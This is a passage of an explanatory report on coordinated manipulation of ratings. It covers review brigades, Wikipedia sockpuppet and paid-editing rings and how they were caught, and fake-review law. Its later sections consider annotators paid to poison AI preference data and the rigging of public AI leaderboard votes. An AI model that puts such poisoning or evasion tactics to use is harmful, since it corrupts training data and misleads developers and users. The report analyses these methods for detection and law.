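Steam leaves the reviews up and lets anyone count them in the score again, so "censorship" is too strong a word for its policy. Deleting reviews, as Metacritic and Yelp have done, comes closer. But most shoppers will see only the default score, so whoever decides which reviews are off-topic has real power over a protest's effect.

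### Telling a bloc from an attacker

These arguments assume that the crowd is real, which the totals alone may not show. In February 2020, the Metacritic user score of the game *Kunai* fell from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day. The studio couldn't think what it had done to offend people, but the attack came from one person, who had registered many sockpuppet accounts with fresh email addresses to show that it was possible. Someone also used sockpuppets to attack *AI: The Somnium Files* that month, and its director appealed to fans for help. Metacritic later removed the false negative ratings but kept the fans' positive ones, which briefly made it the site's highest-rated Nintendo Switch game ever. The fans were real people, but they were also a brigade, because they had answered a call to vote.

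Platforms can catch sockpuppets by checking who owns the accounts, but outsiders have less information. On Metacritic, for example, the public can see who wrote a text review but not who gave a score without one. Checking ownership doesn't help with a bloc of sincere reviewers, because the accounts belong to different people, who may act together simply because they agree. The same problem arises when the public votes on AI models and when annotators who share an outlook judge AI answers.

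One possible defence is to require agreement between people who usually disagree. On the social network X, volunteers write corrections called Community Notes, and a note normally appears only if raters with different leanings find it helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated a group that deliberately marks down helpful notes with a particular slant. When the group reached about 20% of raters, it blocked every helpful note with that slant. The researchers point out that the drop in published notes with that slant could reveal the attack. But the number would also fall if many raters sincerely found those notes unhelpful.

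## How have editing rings worked inside Wikipedia, and how were they caught?

Wikipedia's volunteers settle most disputes by discussion, so a hidden group can win by turning up in numbers. Volunteers constantly have to tell editors who sincerely agree from those who are secretly working together. They have an advantage over outsiders who study Amazon or Metacritic, because almost everything an editor does on Wikipedia is public and dated, and usually stays public for years.

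Editing rings have a lot to gain from cheating on Wikipedia. More than a billion people visit it every month, according to *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, a report by Miller, Smith and colleagues for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Google also uses Wikipedia's text in the information panels it shows with search results, so a change to an article can reach people who never open it.

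### The defences

Every article has a public history, which lists each change with its time and the account that made it. Anyone can compare two versions and undo a change. In the cases below, the history also showed the internet (IP) address of anyone who edited without logging in. Bots and volunteers patrol the changes, and volunteer administrators can lock a page that is under attack. An article normally survives only if its subject is "notable", which roughly means that reputable publications have written about it. Editors argue over doubtful cases in a public deletion debate.

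An editor who suspects that one person is running several accounts can request a sockpuppet investigation and present evidence from the accounts' public edits. A volunteer with special access may then use CheckUser, a tool that shows technical data behind an account's edits, such as IP address, browser and operating system. Owens explains in *The battle to destroy Wikipedia's biggest sockpuppet army* that the aim is to find out whether accounts share a computer, because a shared internet connection can have many unconnected users. The verdicts in the case he describes ranged from "confirmed" through "technically indistinguishable" and "likely" to "inconclusive".

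Few people have CheckUser access, because it exposes private information. In 2019 the English Wikipedia had 30 CheckUsers and the Russian one had five. They can't publish the IP addresses they see, so other editors have to trust them on the technical part of a verdict.

Administrators block the accounts that an investigation identifies. The Arbitration Committee is the highest authority among the volunteers, and its members serve limited terms and make binding decisions. *Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia*, by Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues, explains that the committee can examine conduct across a whole subject area and give administrators extra powers there. This helps against a group of real, separate people, because CheckUser may find nothing to link their accounts.

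### Wiki-PR and the editors who never disagreed

In August 2012, someone proposed deleting the English Wikipedia's article on CyberSafe, a British encryption company. Every statement in the article had a footnote, but when an editor called DocTree clicked on the links, he or she found that the sources discussed internet security in general and weren't really about CyberSafe.

Several accounts then arrived to defend the article. They had either no editing history or a history of working on similar articles about obscure companies and people, and their arguments were so alike that one person might have written them all. DocTree reported five accounts. A CheckUser investigation confirmed that they were sockpuppets and that there were many more. Other volunteers traced further accounts by looking at which articles the sockpuppets had edited and who else had edited them. By September 2013 they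 had confirmed 323 accounts and suspected another 84. One administrator spent 12 hours in one day checking, labelling and blocking 199 of them, and estimated that he was at most a quarter of the way through.

It was also suspicious that several of the accounts would work on an article at the same time without ever using its talk page, where editors normally discuss changes. DocTree told Owens that real editors rarely work together on an article without disagreeing.

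CheckUser could not be used to identify publicly who was behind the accounts, so Owens emailed a few dozen companies whose articles had disappeared. The four that replied had all hired Wiki-PR, an American firm that sold Wikipedia articles. *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (The ed17, 2013) described how the firm had avoided the defences. The article appeared in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about the site.

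- Wiki-PR hired freelancers through online job sites. They worked from many different internet connections, which left CheckUser with less to match, and they often changed IP addresses and varied their habits.
- They wrote each new article on a page belonging to a user account and then moved it into the encyclopedia. Volunteers who checked the list of new articles never saw it. An editor had pointed out this loophole in 2007.
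- At least one article cited CNN's iReport, where any member of the public could post, under a label that made it look like CNN's own reporting.

Wiki-PR charged about $500 for an article in 2011 and $2,000 or more by 2013, plus $99 a month to watch for unwelcome changes. Clients who spoke to Owens had paid $500 to $1,000. At those prices, the firm could put far more work into each job than an Amazon seller who gives away a phone charger for a review. It also manufactured evidence of notability. One client said the firm had arranged seven articles about his company.

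The evidence linking all 323 accounts to Wiki-PR is weaker than press reports suggested. The investigation is named after its oldest account, Morning277, which had made more than 6,000 edits since November 2008. Wiki-PR was founded more than two years after that, in February 2011. Roxanne Palmer of the International Business Times reported that someone other than Wiki-PR might have been running Morning277. The account's owner could have joined the firm later, but the dates support her doubt. Owens also did not confirm Wiki-PR's claim that it had Wikipedia administrators on its staff.

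The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Wikipedia, sent Wiki-PR a cease-and-desist letter, and in June 2014 it amended its terms of use to deal with paid advocacy. But the business carried on as Status Labs. The Signpost (2020) reports that in December 2019 the Wall Street Journal named five rich people believed to be using Status Labs to clean up Wikipedia articles.

### Orangemoody and the rejected authors

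The CheckUser team named the Orangemoody case after the first sockpuppet it found in a much larger group. The ring found customers through draft articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had rejected, which anyone can see. Each rejected draft is likely to come from someone who wants an article and doesn't know how to get it accepted.

According to Slate (2015), the sockpuppets contacted these people and offered to get their articles published for a fee. Once a customer had paid, the ring asked for further monthly payments to maintain and defend the article. In some cases it threatened to have the article deleted if the payments stopped. Wikipedia called this extortionate, and sometimes close to blackmail. The accounts had first made small, harmless edits until they were "autoconfirmed", a basic level of trust that new accounts lack.

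In the summer of 2015, Wikipedia volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles, mostly promotional ones about businesses, business people and artists. In a statement quoted in *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015), the Wikimedia Foundation said the edits were similar enough to point to one coordinated group. One volunteer later told Prieto Chavana and colleagues that this was when the community woke up to the problem.

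The figure of 381 is probably too low, because CheckUser data lasts for only a limited time and the team could not look back to the beginning. Wikipedia's *Long-term abuse/Orangemoody* traces the operation to an account from February 2012 and still lists the operation as active. It includes a request for editors to report new accounts that behave the same way, which is the best they can do once the old technical data has gone. Behaviour is weaker evidence than a shared computer, though, because a rival firm might use the same methods.

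### One man in 335 languages

In late 2024, David Woodard, a little-known American artist and musician, had Wikipedia articles in more languages than any other subject, having overtaken the United States. *The article in the most languages* (Grnrchst, 2025) reports that a volunteer went through all 335 articles and found that all but six came from an account called Swmmng, from anonymous IP addresses, or from accounts used for little else. Editors with no apparent connection to the campaign had created the other six. Grnrchst estimates that as many as 200 accounts took part over more than a decade.

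The campaign changed its methods as it went:

1. Between August 2017 and March 2019, Swmmng created Woodard articles in at least 92 languages, about one every six days. Most were very short and were probably machine translations.
2. From December 2018, anonymous editors joined in from IP addresses around the world. Someone in South Korea, for example, appeared to be translating the article into Pennsylvania Dutch. Many of the addresses were open proxies, which let a person hide where they are. In March 2019 a volunteer asked Swmmng about the articles, and the translations almost stopped.
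3. Between December 2021 and June 2025, 183 different accounts each created one article, again at a rate of about one a week. Each account put a single picture on its profile page and made dozens of small edits to unrelated articles. Then it created the Woodard article, made about a dozen more small edits and fell silent.

The last method would have evaded most of the group detectors built for reviews. GSRank, for example, examines only groups whose members have reviewed at least three of the same products. The 183 Woodard accounts each wrote for a different language edition, so their main articles did not overlap. Linking the accounts requires treating all the articles about Woodard as one target.

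Nobody was in a position to do that routinely, because each community dealt with its own article. Editors on the Italian Wikipedia noticed something odd, deleted their article and deleted it again when a new account brought it back. Polish editors removed one of Swmmng's articles from public view because it was gibberish, and another account recreated it within a week. The campaign finally came to light when curious readers asked why this man had more articles than any country.

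The public record then showed that the accounts used identical wording to describe their changes, and that in 2023 and 2024 they all began adding Woodard's middle name. They inserted his name into at least 93 articles on the English Wikipedia, including the one on pliers. They also uploaded close-up photographs of him that looked like selfies, one taken during the Czech lockdown of April 2020.

A sockpuppet investigation later confirmed the links between the main accounts. Grnrchst concluded that Woodard or someone close to him was responsible. The photographs and Swmmng's articles about his wife's family make that plausible, but CheckUser can connect accounts only to each other, so Woodard's own involvement remains an inference.

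Volunteers who look after the smaller Wikipedias deleted 235 of the articles, and the other communities decided what to do with theirs. A month later, 20 articles were left. The campaign also damaged goodwill. An editor on the Wikipedia in Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, had been delighted to see another native speaker join, and then learned that the newcomer was a sockpuppet.

### Edits small enough to last

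Unlike Woodard's promoters, who drew attention by doing too much, reputation firms that work for governments and billionaires have tried to do as little as possible. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported that Portland Communications had hired middlemen to change articles for clients, including the state of Qatar. Six former employees who had been involved in some of the work said Qatar wanted readers to see less criticism at the start of its article. Wikipedia's volunteers had caught Portland before, and one former employee said, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught." The firm now kept its name off the edits.

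The journalists checked this account against the public edits and found that the editors had buried critical reporting under more favourable material or changed how it was qualified. The editors had also obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Portland and Qatar did not reply to the Bureau's questions. The article history can show what changed and when, but the evidence of who paid for it comes from the former employees. The Bureau spent months winning their confidence, since people who work in public relations usually sign confidentiality agreements.

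Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a University of Toronto researcher, on why such edits survive. He says other editors quickly notice blatant changes, but small ones are "hardly noticeable", which makes the version they promote seem credible.

In 2020, two French Wikipedia volunteers published an investigation in which they had posed as customers of paid-editing firms. One agency told them that it couldn't remove well-sourced criticism, because moderators would put it back, but offered to hide the criticism among new positive material. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) reports that some other firms did try to delete such criticism. The French Wikipedia closed more than 200 accounts after the investigation. The founder of two of the PR companies involved told Le Monde that his firm was only providing training.

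### Gaining trusted roles

An outsider's edits have to get past the volunteers. A ring that places its own members among them can approve its own work, and this happened on the Russian Wikipedia in 2019. Meduza's *Revenge of the editors*, from an independent Russian news site, tells the story. (Some of the articles that the group edited included material about Meduza itself.)

On the Russian Wikipedia, trusted editors called patrollers approve other people's changes. A lower rank, autopatroller, lets editors make changes without approval. The account Oldfishkeeper was opened in January 2019 and first edited articles on chemistry and technology, adding a paragraph on non-ferrous metals to the article about the Bessemer steelmaking process. By 17 February it was adding criticism from pro-government sources to articles about opposition politicians and journalists, and praise to articles about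 regional governors. It soon became an autopatroller and applied to become a patroller.

Mikhail Gruznov, whose company runs projects on the Russian Wikipedia, noticed the change of subject and found 11 more accounts with similar habits. Nine of the 12 were new. Until the new accounts earned their own ranks, older ones approved their edits, including many neutral edits that seemed to be padding. The most active of the older accounts, Zergeist2, had the power to delete whole pages.

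On 2 July, Gruznov asked the CheckUsers to investigate, and they answered two days later. Eight of the accounts belonged to different people, who had coordinated outside Wikipedia and, in at least one case, appeared to have each other's passwords. Several had followed similar or identical instructions. One of the 12 accounts also had four sockpuppets. Administrators blocked seven of the 12. Two that had coordinated with the others stayed unblocked because the CheckUsers thought they had broken no formal rule, which meant only the Arbitration Committee could block them.

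The CheckUsers could not tell who had organised the group, but they said Zergeist2 very probably belonged to a man whose earlier account Wikipedia had banned in 2009. The email address on that old account belonged to Sergey Nesterovich, co-founder of an alternative encyclopedia for Russian nationalists. He denied any connection and said he had changed computers, homes and internet providers several times since the ban. His objection has some force, since Wikipedia doesn't normally keep technical data for that long. But the old account's edits were still public, and the CheckUsers could have compared them with Zergeist2's.

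At about the same time as the Russian group was seeking promotion, users linked to a group in mainland China already held higher positions. In September 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven of these users and removed the administrator powers of 12 more. It described an "infiltration" that had reached elected bodies and positions with access to personal information. The Foundation acted itself rather than leaving the matter to local volunteers. Miller and colleagues call this the clearest sign of a state's strategic attempt to change Wikipedia. In the statement they quote, the Foundation said that the group wanted to promote "the aims of China", but did not say that the Chinese government directed it.

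A group that makes up most of a small community may not need to hide. On the Croatian Wikipedia, editors and administrators with far-right views distorted articles for more than a decade, playing down the crimes of the country's Nazi-allied wartime regime. Miller and colleagues call this "community capture". Wikipedia's ordinary defences do little against it, because the people who would normally enforce the rules belong to the group.

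Companies can also pay editors who are already trusted. One expert interviewed by Miller and colleagues alleged that a company on the Ukrainian Wikipedia paid editors to withdraw proposals to delete its clients' articles, and blackmailed others. Interviewees said that some paid editors had become administrators or patrollers, though most lost the role when volunteers found out. One interviewee thought that an editor who called somebody a state agent was more likely to be punished than the person accused.

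### What software can find

These groups were caught because a person noticed something strange. Miller and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could do some of the noticing. They collected the accounts that had edited the English Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and were later banned. There were 89, mostly banned for sockpuppetry, and 86 after the researchers removed three bots. Smallbones points out in *From Russia with WikiLove* that using banned accounts meant the researchers didn't have to decide for themselves who had broken the rules.

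The researchers then mapped the other articles that two or more of the 86 accounts had edited. Several of the accounts had often edited similar articles, which the researchers interpreted as a way to avoid notice. One account that makes 500 slanted edits about a war is easier to spot than ten accounts that make 50 each and look like separate people with a passing interest. Some of the edits added links to Russian state media and repeated the Kremlin's version of events.

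The pattern has other possible explanations. A person who returns under a new name after every ban will also leave edits spread over many accounts, whether or not they planned it. Honest editors may overlap too, because people who care about one article on a war tend to edit the others. The study can't show that they overlap less, since it looked only at banned accounts. Smallbones adds that some press coverage treated the network as proof of Russian government editing, though the study didn't establish who had commissioned the edits.

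Similar writing is an older clue, and it was one of the reasons DocTree reported the accounts that defended CyberSafe. It works best when one person runs all the accounts. Wiki-PR's freelancers presumably each had their own style, and the wording of a two-sentence machine translation into Zulu is little help in identifying the person who ordered it.

Prieto Chavana and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first ISD study, compared the meaning of edits instead of their style. They collected 13,483 edits by 1,988 editors to the war article and related pages. Wikipedia had blocked 855 of the editors, 322 of them for sockpuppetry. A language model turned each edit, with some of the surrounding text, into a list of numbers, so that edits with similar meanings got similar lists. The researchers averaged each editor's lists, and a program then looked for editors with similar averages and found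 176 groups of at least five.

Blocked and unblocked editors did not separate. Most groups reflected the subject people wrote about, even though the researchers had chosen settings that favoured groups whose members had been blocked for the same reason. Some groups did bring sockpuppets together. The researchers picked out these three, among others, after ranking the groups by how many blocked members they had:

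| What the edits were about | Editors in the group | Sockpuppets | Sockpuppets known to be run by one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Ukraine is in Central or Eastern Europe | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Casualties of the war | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Figures comparing Russia and Ukraine, such as army sizes | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The three groups, which were some of the method's best results, contain 27 editors, 13 of them known sockpuppets. If administrators had blocked everyone in these groups, they would have blocked 14 editors with no finding of sockpuppetry against them. Part of the problem is that opponents in an argument write about the same thing. Another group of ten, for example, included editors fighting over whether to write "Ukraine" or "the Ukraine".

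Prieto Chavana and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to choose accounts for closer examination and leaving the decision to Wikipedia's human investigators. That seems right, since an investigator who already has one suspect could use a list of ten similar editors, as long as nobody treats the list as proof.

### Patience and the public record

Patient rings earned trust by doing ordinary, useful work. Grnrchst describes Swmmng's early articles on Czech art as "genuinely good", and Meduza reported nothing wrong with Oldfishkeeper's paragraph on metallurgy. A stricter quality test would not have stopped either account. Promotion to Wikipedia's lower ranks depends heavily on how much an editor has done, and someone with a hidden purpose can do as much as anyone else.

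Building up an account did not always take long. Oldfishkeeper turned to politics about a month after it first appeared, and the later Woodard accounts needed only a few dozen small edits each. Higher positions take more work to reach, but a ring with rich clients can pay for that work. One volunteer told Prieto Chavana and colleagues that if a single article brought in 10,000, a firm could support a team of people building up reputations.

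Because the rings worked slowly, they left long records. Orangemoody had been running for more than three years when the CheckUsers exposed it, and the Woodard accounts ran for about 11 years. Every harmless edit that helped an account look normal also went into the public history, where the same routine repeated 183 times looked abnormal. Grnrchst needed no special access to see this, and in 2025 could check edits from 2017 for signs that nobody had thought to look for at the time. An AI developer could check its annotators' past choices in the same way only if it had recorded who made each choice and when.

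Wikipedia's record is incomplete, though. The technical data expires first, so nobody knows how many accounts Orangemoody had before 2015. Cleanup then removes more of the record. Some of the links to edits that Grnrchst gave as evidence no longer work because administrators have since deleted the articles.

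## Has the law reduced fake reviews?

Wikipedia's volunteers could block Wiki-PR's accounts but could not fine the firm, which carried on as Status Labs. Regulators and courts can do more. The United States has had a rule specifically against fake reviews in force since 21 October 2024, and Britain and the European Union have similar laws. But American regulators have brought only a few cases under their rule, and there is no good evidence yet that fake reviews have become rarer.

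### Suing without a special rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued over fake reviews before the rule existed. It used Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2017, for example, it acted against trampoline sellers who ran review sites they presented as independent.

In February 2019, the FTC brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent retailer's site. It alleged that Cure Encapsulations, which sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon, had paid a website to produce five-star reviews. The settlement included a $12.8 million judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend once the company and its owner had paid $50,000 and settled some unpaid taxes.

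Section 5 can also apply when every published review is real. Mayer Brown (2022) describes the FTC's case against the clothing retailer Fashion Nova, which used an outside service to hold back reviews of three stars or fewer. The company had never said that it published every review, but the FTC argued that it implied this through its review page. Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million to settle.

In 2021, the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to get money from offenders by taking away what the law firm Mintz calls the agency's primary enforcement tool (*Show Me The Money*, 2026). A specific rule gives the FTC another way to get money, because a court can impose civil penalties on a business that knowingly breaks it. DLA Piper (2025) considers this one of the rule's main advantages for the agency.

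### What the American rule bans

In August 2024, the FTC published the final text of its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, usually called the Consumer Review Rule. It bans six practices, and what an offender must have known varies by practice.

| Practice | Who breaks the rule | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews and testimonials | A business that writes, creates or sells one, or buys one about itself | For buyers, that they knew or should have known it was false |
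| Paying for a verdict | A business that offers a reward for a positive or negative review | None stated |
| Undisclosed insider reviews | Managers who review their own business, or who get staff or relatives to do so, without disclosure | Varies with the insider's role |
| Posing as an independent reviewer | A business that misrepresents a site or organisation it controls as independent | None stated |
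| Suppressing bad reviews | Anyone who uses groundless legal threats or intimidation; a business that hides bad reviews while implying it shows most of them | For public accusations against a reviewer, that they knew the accusation was false or were reckless |
| Fake followers, views and likes | Anyone who buys or sells them to exaggerate influence for a commercial purpose | That they knew or should have known they were fake |

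The "should have known" standard does not require a business to investigate every review. But FTC staff say a business that buys reviews can't ignore warning signs such as reviews that appear too soon after the product is purchased to reflect real use, an unusually large number in a short time, or reviews that mention the wrong product. Civil penalties also require that the business knew, or that the circumstances imply it knew, that a rule prohibited its conduct.

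Under this rule, a seller who refunds the price of a phone charger only if the buyer leaves a five-star review breaks the ban on paying for reviews that must be positive or negative. A broker who arranges the deal also breaks it. The shopper who takes the refund and posts the review does not, because these bans apply to businesses, although someone who writes fake reviews as a business could be liable. Only the government can enforce the rule, so rival sellers can't sue under it.

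The rule also covers false accounts of a reviewer's experience, but not insincere opinions. If a reviewer used a kettle and writes that she likes it when she doesn't, FTC staff do not count her review as false. A company that paid her to write that she likes it would still break the ban on buying positive reviews.

A website that only hosts reviews has no duty under the rule to check them, but it can't mislead people about where they came from. In a separate case, the FTC accused the review platform Sitejabber of falsely claiming that its reviews came from customers who had experienced the product or service.

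The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent to businesses in December 2025. Agencies usually raise maximum penalties for inflation every January. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget office cancelled that year's increase because a lapse in government funding had left it without inflation data for October 2025. On 29 October 2026, the FTC still gave $53,088 as the maximum for a different rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026).

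### Two years of enforcement

On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent letters to ten companies that it believed had broken the rule. It did not name them publicly, but Near Media's *5-Star Fraud* used a freedom of information request to identify them as three personal injury law firms, an accountancy firm and six property managers. According to the letters, the law firms gave employees about $50 for each five-star review they obtained from friends or relatives who had never been clients. One property manager entered tenants in a raffle for a 50-inch television if they posted five stars.

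The letters gave each company five business days to describe how it would comply, but they were not formal findings of guilt. Near Media points out that companies can no longer plead ignorance of the rule if they break it after receiving a letter, which makes civil penalties easier to obtain.

On the same day, the FTC abandoned a different approach to fake reviews by setting aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, its reasons included that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the FTC's position that it can't condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". A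 business that posts reviews written by such a tool is still liable for them.

The FTC also began to use the rule in lawsuits. According to a court order, it added the rule to its complaint in a case over business opportunities and credit repair. In April 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that it said would make children taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that the company gave customers free or discounted products in exchange for five-star reviews. Bots posing as real people also posted comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages.

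The final order included a $4 million judgment against the company and its two owners, but they had to pay only $750,000 because the FTC accepted that they could not afford more (FTC, 2026). The order also covers the unsupported health claims, so it is unknown how much of the judgment was for the fake reviews.

The Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service on the FTC's behalf over a larger alleged operation. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) dates the complaint to 11 May 2026. The government alleges that the Chicago company created thousands of online profiles for home-repair businesses that did not exist, and added fake five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from angry customers. Callers who thought they had reached a local plumber could be talking to someone in the Philippines. According to the Department of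 Justice, the complaint seeks civil penalties, compensation for consumers and a permanent injunction.

In two cases from October 2026, the law the FTC used depended on whether it had identified who was behind the reviews. The Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) compares them. Digital Forensics sold help to victims of sextortion, or blackmail over sexual material. The FTC alleged that the company had paid rideshare drivers to write reviews and to photograph its paperwork in different places, as if it had done work there. Because the FTC could say who had paid for the reviews, it charged the company under the rule. GovAssist, which sold passport services, allegedly also displayed fake praise, but the complaint does not identify who wrote or bought it, and the FTC sued over those reviews under Section 5 alone.

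The largest sum came in November 2026, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims about delivery times, customer service, cotton sourcing and reviews. The FTC alleged that Shein automatically published four- and five-star reviews with words like "comfy" but put lower-rated reviews with similar wording through extra screening (Los Angeles Times, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers*, 2026). Shein did not admit liability, and a judge still has to approve the deal (ConsumerAffairs, *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews*).

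### Britain and the European Union

British law puts more responsibility on the websites. The consumer provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which took effect in April 2025, ban people from submitting or commissioning fake reviews and from hiding that a reviewer received an incentive. They also require businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the main enforcer, can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

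Before it had that power, the CMA relied largely on negotiation. In 2021 its pressure led Facebook to remove 16,000 groups that traded in fake reviews. That June the CMA opened an investigation into Amazon and Google. Google signed undertakings in January 2025 and Amazon in June, nearly four years after the investigation began. Both promised to deal more effectively with fake reviews and to penalise the businesses and reviewers behind them. Amazon's promises also covered review hijacking.

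EU Directive 2019/2161, which member states had to apply from May 2022, bans submitting or commissioning false reviews. It also bars businesses from claiming that their reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check. National authorities enforce the law, and in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

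Shortly before the ban took effect, the European Commission and national authorities checked 223 websites and could not confirm that 144 were doing enough to ensure their reviews were genuine. Repeating the check would be a useful test of the directive, although it would measure how well websites check reviews, not how many reviews are fake.

### Amazon's lawsuits and the bribed insiders

Amazon can sue people whom the FTC's rule does not reach. In October 2015, it sued more than 1,100 people who offered reviews for sale on the freelance site Fiverr. It could identify most of them only by username. In July 2022, it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups, one of which had more than 43,000 members. A lawsuit lets Amazon ask a court to make other companies reveal who is behind an account, which Amazon cannot learn from the review alone. Such suits disrupt the trade, as Oak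 and Shafiq found, but recruiters can easily replace a lost group.

Some Amazon sellers got around the review system's defences by paying people inside the company. In September 2020, federal prosecutors in Seattle charged six people, most of them consultants to Amazon sellers, over more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. Prosecutors said that in return, the bribed workers reinstated suspended accounts and products, suspended competitors, and handed over confidential files, including information on how Amazon ranked search results and reviews. One defendant allegedly took bribes as a seller-support worker in Hyderabad, India, then became a consultant and paid his former colleagues.

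Prosecutors put the sellers' commercial benefit at more than $100 million, about a thousand times the value of the bribes. One of the consultants, a former Amazon employee named Rohit Kadimisetty, received ten months in prison and a $50,000 fine. A prison sentence is a much stronger threat than the sanctions in the review cases, and prosecutors could trace payments and internal access records. The insiders also had powers that no reviewer has, since a single employee could reverse a suspension.

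### Does any of this deter sellers?

The American penalty is severe on paper. For a seller who spends $19.37 on each fake review, as in the $25 product example, even a one in 2,700 chance of paying the full $53,088 would double the expected cost of a review.

Actual payments are much smaller. If TruHeight's website had 3,000 reviews by employees, the $750,000 comes to $250 per review, even if all of it was for the reviews and none for the health claims. In the Cure Encapsulations case, the $50,000 payment was less than 0.5% of the judgment. A small company can avoid a large payment by pleading that it can't afford one, although naming the owners personally, as the FTC did in both cases, makes it harder for them to close the business and start again.

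Near Media expects abuses to continue if the only consequence is a letter and a plan to do better, especially as the FTC did so little to publicize the ten recipients. That seems right for businesses that have never heard of the letters. But a law firm or landlord with a reputation to protect has good reason to stop after receiving one, and competitors' lawyers may tell their clients about the letter.

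The greater difficulty is that most of the sellers and agents whom researchers traced in the Amazon trade were in China, Pakistan or Bangladesh. All ten warning letters went to American businesses. The Shein settlement shows that the FTC can get a great deal of money from a company based abroad, but Shein is famous and sells heavily to Americans. A small seller in Shenzhen can drop one brand name and register another. Amazon controls the seller's account and its place in the search results, so it can penalize the seller even when an American court judgment might never be collected.

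It is still unclear whether the rule has changed behaviour, because there is no good measurement from before and after. Overgoor and colleagues estimated coordinated reviewing from 2023 data, so their estimate could serve as a baseline. Applying the same method to reviews from 2025 or 2026 would show whether the share had fallen, though a fall could also come from better filters or from sellers who had learned to avoid detection. Case counts can't replace this measurement, because they can rise with either more fraud or more enforcement.

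### Which laws would reach a dishonest annotator?

The Consumer Review Rule would almost certainly not apply if PennyHeron, the invented money-transfer company, paid annotators to prefer answers that recommend it. Under the rule, a consumer review must appear on a website or platform that receives and displays such evaluations, but an annotator's choice goes into a private dataset. The choice is also an opinion about two answers, and the annotator does not claim to have used PennyHeron. No known court case deals with annotator poisoning, so how other laws would apply has to be inferred.

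Contract law is the most obvious route. An annotator who has agreed to give honest judgments breaks that agreement by selling them, and her employer can dismiss her, withhold pay where the law allows, or sue. The damages she could pay would be trivial next to the cost of retraining a model, especially if she earns two dollars an hour. A developer might recover more from the company that supplied her, if their contract made that company responsible for the quality of the work. PennyHeron has no contract with the developer, but a court might hold it liable for inducing others to break theirs.

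Fraud law could apply to both the annotator and PennyHeron. US wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception, which may describe an annotator who collects wages for judgments she has falsified. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Kousisis v. United States* helps prosecutors because it allows a conviction for obtaining a contract through an important lie, even if the defendant did not mean to cause a financial loss. The fraud case is weaker against someone who dishonestly presses a chatbot's thumbs-up button for a political cause, since that person gets no money from the developer.

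Bribery law may fit better when an outsider pays an annotator. The Amazon prosecution relied partly on state law against commercial bribery, which typically forbids paying an employee or agent to act against an employer's interests. An annotator who works through a broker may be an independent contractor, and whether the law covers her would depend on the state.

Computer misuse laws apply more readily to impostors than to dishonest employees. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access under the main federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use that database. By the same reasoning, an annotator who logs in with her own account probably has authorised access, whatever she enters. Someone who logs in with a stolen identity or password is much more likely to be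 breaking that law.

The same US law also punishes people who intentionally damage a computer system without authorisation, and damage includes harm to the integrity of data. Prosecutors could argue that false choices corrupt the dataset, while the defence would answer that the developer had authorised her to make choices. An English court rejected a similar defence in *DPP v Lennon* in 2006, holding that a company's willingness to receive emails did not extend to the millions that a former employee sent to overwhelm its server. A British prosecutor might say that a developer consents only to honest judgments, but a wrong answer is much harder to recognise than a flood of emails.

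Section 5 of the FTC Act might apply to PennyHeron itself. In July 2025, the FTC used it against practices the review rule does not cover, including payments to customers who removed honest criticism. Secretly paying for a chatbot's recommendation could mislead consumers similarly, but the FTC would have to link the payments to what the chatbot later told people.

In each of these cases, someone would have to prove that the annotator meant to deceive. The recorded choice alone can't prove that, but it might be proved with messages, payments, a witness, or written instructions like those agents send to Amazon reviewers.

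## Can public votes on AI systems be rigged?

Most of the legal routes against a dishonest annotator depend on her contract or wages, so they barely apply to the many people who judge AI answers on public websites without pay. The best-known site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone can vote there, as on Metacritic, but voters compare two AI answers, as annotators do. Several research teams have worked out how someone could rig the voting, testing their methods on copies of the site's past votes.

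### How Arena ranks models

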